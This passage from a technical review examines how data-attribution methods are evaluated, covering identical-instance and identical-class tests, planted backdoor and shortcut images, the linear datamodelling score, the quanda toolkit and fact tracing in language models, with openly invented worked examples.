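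where $\theta^{+}$ are the parameters after a little more training on all the data and $\theta^{+}_{-i}$ are those after the same amount of training without example $i$. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of further training in itself. The averages are over the random order of the data, which slides from IBM Research give as the other necessary correction.

Wei and colleagues show that existing gradient methods all approximate this measure in different ways. On tables, images and text, first-order methods (those that use gradients but no Hessian) sometimes approximated it well, but less so as the further training continued. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate. For a very small amount of further training, the measure is close to Grad-Dot, which hardly ever passes the identical-instance test. A method that fails the test can therefore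 be giving the correct answer for a different target, so a fair test has to state its target in advance.

### Planting the answer

When the true effects are unknown, researchers can plant examples whose effect they know in advance. Karthikeyan and Søgaard recommend this as a replacement for the two tests. They use a backdoor, a visual mark that makes a network produce a chosen output. For MNIST, they added the mark to 100 training images of 0 and relabelled them as 1, so that the network would learn to classify marked images as 1. They then explained its predictions on 100 marked test images of 0. A good attribution score should be higher for the planted images than for the clean 0s or 1s.

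When scores were averaged over 20 networks, every method tested passed on MNIST, but only Grad-Cos and the two versions of TracIn passed on CoMNIST. The paper's introduction lists Grad-Cos as failing on one dataset, which contradicts the results section. Scores varied widely between individual networks.

The backdoor test assumes that the planted images dominate the network's prediction. As a group they surely do, since without them the network would not learn to connect the mark with the answer "1". But deleting one of the 100 images leaves 99 that can take its place, so its leave-one-out effect may be close to zero. A method that estimates this effect perfectly could therefore fail the backdoor test, just as it can fail the identical-instance test.

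A score could also pass without any information from the network. The marked test images look like 0s and have the predicted label "1". Only the planted images match on both, because clean 0s have the other label and clean 1s look different. Searching the images labelled "1" for the nearest in pixels would therefore probably find the planted ones. Grad-Cos combines label agreement with similarity in much the same way, so its success here is weaker evidence than it seems.

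The shortcut test that Yolcu and colleagues introduced with DualView makes this harder. They mark some training images of one class without changing their labels. They then add the mark to test images of all the other classes and keep the ones that the network now assigns to the marked class. The planted images share nothing obvious with these test images except the mark, so finding the nearest image of the predicted class is less likely to work. Grad-Cos and TracIn were among the methods that failed the later shortcut test on animal photographs, so passing a test with one kind of planted evidence doesn't guarantee passing with another.

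Both designs are also limited as evidence in the dispute about the identical-class test, because the planted images always have the predicted label. Neither design can therefore show whether a score is right to rank an example from another class first. A different kind of planted example could show this. Suppose a maximum-margin classifier sees two features, shape and mark, each equal to +1 or −1.

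| Example | Shape | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Several cats | +1 | +1 |
| Several dogs | −1 | −1 |
| One planted dog | −1 | +1 |
| Test point: a cat without the mark | +1 | −1 |

Without the planted dog, shape and mark are equally good clues, so the classifier gives each a weight of 0.5 and the test cat scores 0, which is undecided. Adding the planted dog makes the mark unreliable, so the classifier uses only shape and the test cat scores 1. Deleting any one of the other animals changes nothing, because identical ones remain. By construction, then, the most influential example for the answer "cat" is a dog, and an attribution score that passes the identical-class test here is wrong.

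A network wouldn't follow this calculation exactly, but researchers could retrain it with and without the planted dogs to check that the dogs have the intended effect. They could then see which scores identify the dogs. This would test the claim about contrasting evidence much more directly than a backdoor does.

### Predicting the results of retraining

Planted examples test only the cases that researchers think to plant. The linear datamodelling score, or LDS, tests attribution on ordinary data by asking whether the scores predict what happens when the model trains on random parts of the training set. Each part $A_j$ has the same size. For one test point, the LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between two lists:

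$$f(z_t, \theta_{A_j}) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{z_i \in A_j} R(z_i, z_t), \qquad j = 1, \dots, s.$$

The first list contains the actual outputs of the $s$ retrained models. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses $f = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The second list contains the predictions, each of which is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in one part.

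Suppose there are four training examples, A, B, C and D, and A is a copy of the test point. Score X gives them the values 1, 3, 0 and −1, and score Y gives them 3, 1, 0 and −1. Retraining on four random pairs produces the following results.

| Training examples | Actual output | Prediction from X | Prediction from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.4 | 4 | 4 |
| B and D | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
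| C and D | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |

Score X puts the four outputs in the right order, so its LDS is 1. Score Y swaps the middle two and gets 0.8. Yet only Y passes the identical-instance test. X has the higher LDS because it reflects that the copy matters less than B in this example.

With realistic numbers, the LDS is much less sensitive to which example comes first. If there are 5,000 training examples and each part contains half of them, swapping the top two scores changes the prediction only for parts that contain exactly one of those two examples. For those parts, the sum of 2,500 scores changes only by the difference between the two swapped scores. A method can therefore rank the wrong example first despite an excellent LDS, or the right one despite a mediocre LDS. The LDS is good evidence about a whole set of scores, but weak evidence about a single failed test.

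Adding up individual examples' scores also ignores redundancy among them. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores whole groups by how much less certain the model becomes about a test point when the group is missing. This measure favours varied groups over repeated versions of the same example. For single examples, it agrees with classical influence scores.

A method's LDS also depends on how carefully it is tuned. Wang and colleagues measured the LDS with 50 retrained models for an image network on MNIST, another on a two-class version of CIFAR, and the language model GPT-2. For one version of the influence function, raising the damping constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best settings differed between datasets, and scores computed from a later stage of training were sometimes worse, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Comparing methods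 at their default settings may therefore reflect the choice of defaults more than the quality of the methods. Trying many settings would require too much retraining to be practical, so Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose the damping constant without retraining.

The same caution applies to the identical-class test, because the choice of damping constant may also decide whether a method passes it.

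### Do the rankings agree?

The 2025 journal version of *DualXDA* reports both the LDS and the class test for the same methods and models. On the animal photographs, DualDA scored perfectly on the class test but ranked third on the LDS, so at least two methods predicted retraining better than DualDA did.

This evidence is limited. It comes from one dataset, and Yolcu and colleagues chose DualDA's sparsity setting separately for each measure, so its two results may come from different versions of the method. They summarise each method by its average rank over all the measures. This is reasonable for finding a good all-round method, but it gives a near-automatic pass on the class test as much weight as success at predicting retraining. Correlating the two rankings, with the label-only baseline included, would better show whether the class test can stand in for retraining.

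Software for making that comparison already exists. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) introduced *quanda*, a toolkit for evaluating attribution methods, because evaluation had received much less attention than the methods themselves. In July 2026, its documentation listed the class and subclass tests as "class detection" and "subclass detection", but did not list the identical-instance test.

The toolkit classifies its tests sensibly. It lists the LDS under "ground truth" and the class and subclass tests under "downstream task evaluators", alongside the search for mislabelled data. It also justifies the class test only for attributions based on similarity, as Hanawa and colleagues did in their published version. But a user who looks only at the table of results will see a higher class-detection score presented as better, whatever the method is for.

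Two other measures in the toolkit address weaknesses of the class test. Top-K cardinality counts how many different training examples appear in the explanations for a set of test points, so it shows when a method returns the same few images for a whole class. The mixed-datasets test trains a model on two sources, such as CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten zeros, and checks whether the training zeros rank highest when the model classifies a new zero.

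quanda offers ready-made benchmarks for both class detection and the LDS on MNIST, CIFAR-10, the animal photographs and a text dataset called QNLI. The LDS benchmark is the most expensive in the toolkit, according to quanda's *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, and uses 100 retrained models by default. But the models are available to download, so a researcher could compare the two rankings on all four datasets without retraining anything.

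### Language models

The identical-class test has no obvious counterpart for language models, because they predict the next token. One could treat each token as a class and require the top-ranked text to contain the predicted token, but almost any text would pass if that token were a common word.

The identical-instance test carries over to text more easily, as the task of finding a statement's source. If the source is an exact copy, a search for matching words can easily find it without the model, so success on exact copies shows as little as it does for images. Paraphrases are harder to find, but a program that compares meanings could find many of them, also without the model. An evaluation therefore needs a text-search baseline, for the same reason the class test needs a label-only baseline.

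quanda includes three measures for tracing facts. Mean reciprocal rank takes the position of the first text that entails the fact, divides 1 by it, and averages over all the facts. If the first supporting texts for three facts are in positions 1, 4 and 10, the result is $(1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45$. Recall@k is the share of facts with a supporting text among the top $k$, which for the same three facts and $k = 5$ is two thirds. Both measure retrieval. A text can state a fact that the model learned from somewhere else, and deleting it would then change nothing.

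The third measure, tail patch, takes one training step on the retrieved texts and records how much more probable the correct answer becomes. This measures how the model changes when it sees the text once more, rather than how it would differ if it had never seen the text. If the model already knows the fact well from 200 copies of a text, one more step on that text may do very little. Tail patch also favours methods that estimate the effect of a single step, such as Grad-Dot.

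*Bergson* provides the first open-source versions of three leading attribution methods, MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, that work on very large language models. Whichever method they use, researchers can plant invented facts in the training data. Unlike a real fact, an invented one can't have been learned from any other text, so the planted texts as a group must be responsible. If several planted texts state the same fact, planting it doesn't show which of them mattered most.

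### A fair version of the two tests

The original identical-instance test requires every score to rank the test point's copy first, and the identical-class test requires an example from the predicted class to rank first. It would be fairer to first measure how often the required ranking is correct. For a score meant to estimate the effect of deletion, this means running the tests on averaged retraining effects. If those effects pass the identical-class test at 70% of test points, a method that passes at 100% is wrong at 30% of them.

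Retraining separately for every example would take too long. Training many models on random halves of the data, as Meeus and colleagues did, is more practical because the same models can be used to estimate every example's effect. When the test point is also a training example, researchers should estimate other examples' effects only from models trained on it, since the question is about a model that has already seen it.

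Noise needs particular care because both tests depend only on which training example ranks first. Suppose there are 5,000 examples and each measured effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of these errors is typically about 0.037. A copy with a true effect of 0.03 would usually fail to rank first, even if no other example had any effect. The measured pass rate would be too low, which would wrongly seem to support the tests' critics.

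Most of this bias would disappear if researchers used one set of models to pick a few candidates for first place and a separate set to measure their effects. They should count a test point as undecided if its top two candidates are still too close to tell apart.

The results should also distinguish memorised examples from typical ones, since the identical-instance test is much more reliable for memorised examples. An invented set of results for 200 test points shows why. Each test point is a copy of a training example, and score X always ranks that example first.

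| | Memorised | Typical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test points | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Retraining puts the copy first | 76 | 48 | 124 |
| Score X puts the copy first | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Score X and retraining name the same example | 76 | 48 | 124 |
| Score Y puts the copy first | 74 | 54 | 128 |
| Score Y and retraining name the same example | 72 | 90 | 162 |

X passes the original test at every test point, while Y passes at only 64% of them. But Y correctly identifies the example that matters most at 81% of the test points, compared with 62% for X. The two scores are almost equally good on memorised examples, and all of Y's advantage comes from typical ones. The number of passes isn't enough to judge a score, even when it is close to the number for retraining, because the score could pass at the wrong test points.

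For the identical-class test, the same table needs a row for the label-only baseline, which always passes. If a method agrees with retraining no more often than this baseline, the results show only that it can use labels. Researchers should report results for similarity-based explanation separately, because its aim is to find a good precedent, and the right standard for that is a study with users rather than the effect of deletion.

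Three studies each carried out part of this procedure, but none carried out all of it. Karthikeyan and Søgaard averaged leave-one-out effects, but on new images and without counting how often those effects pass the two tests. Feldman and Zhang measured memorisation, and Yolcu and colleagues used the class test alongside the LDS. Meeus and colleagues' experiment comes closest to supplying the data for the whole procedure. With their 1,000 language models, a researcher could count how often a question-answer pair is its own strongest influence and compare the results with any attribution score, without training another model.
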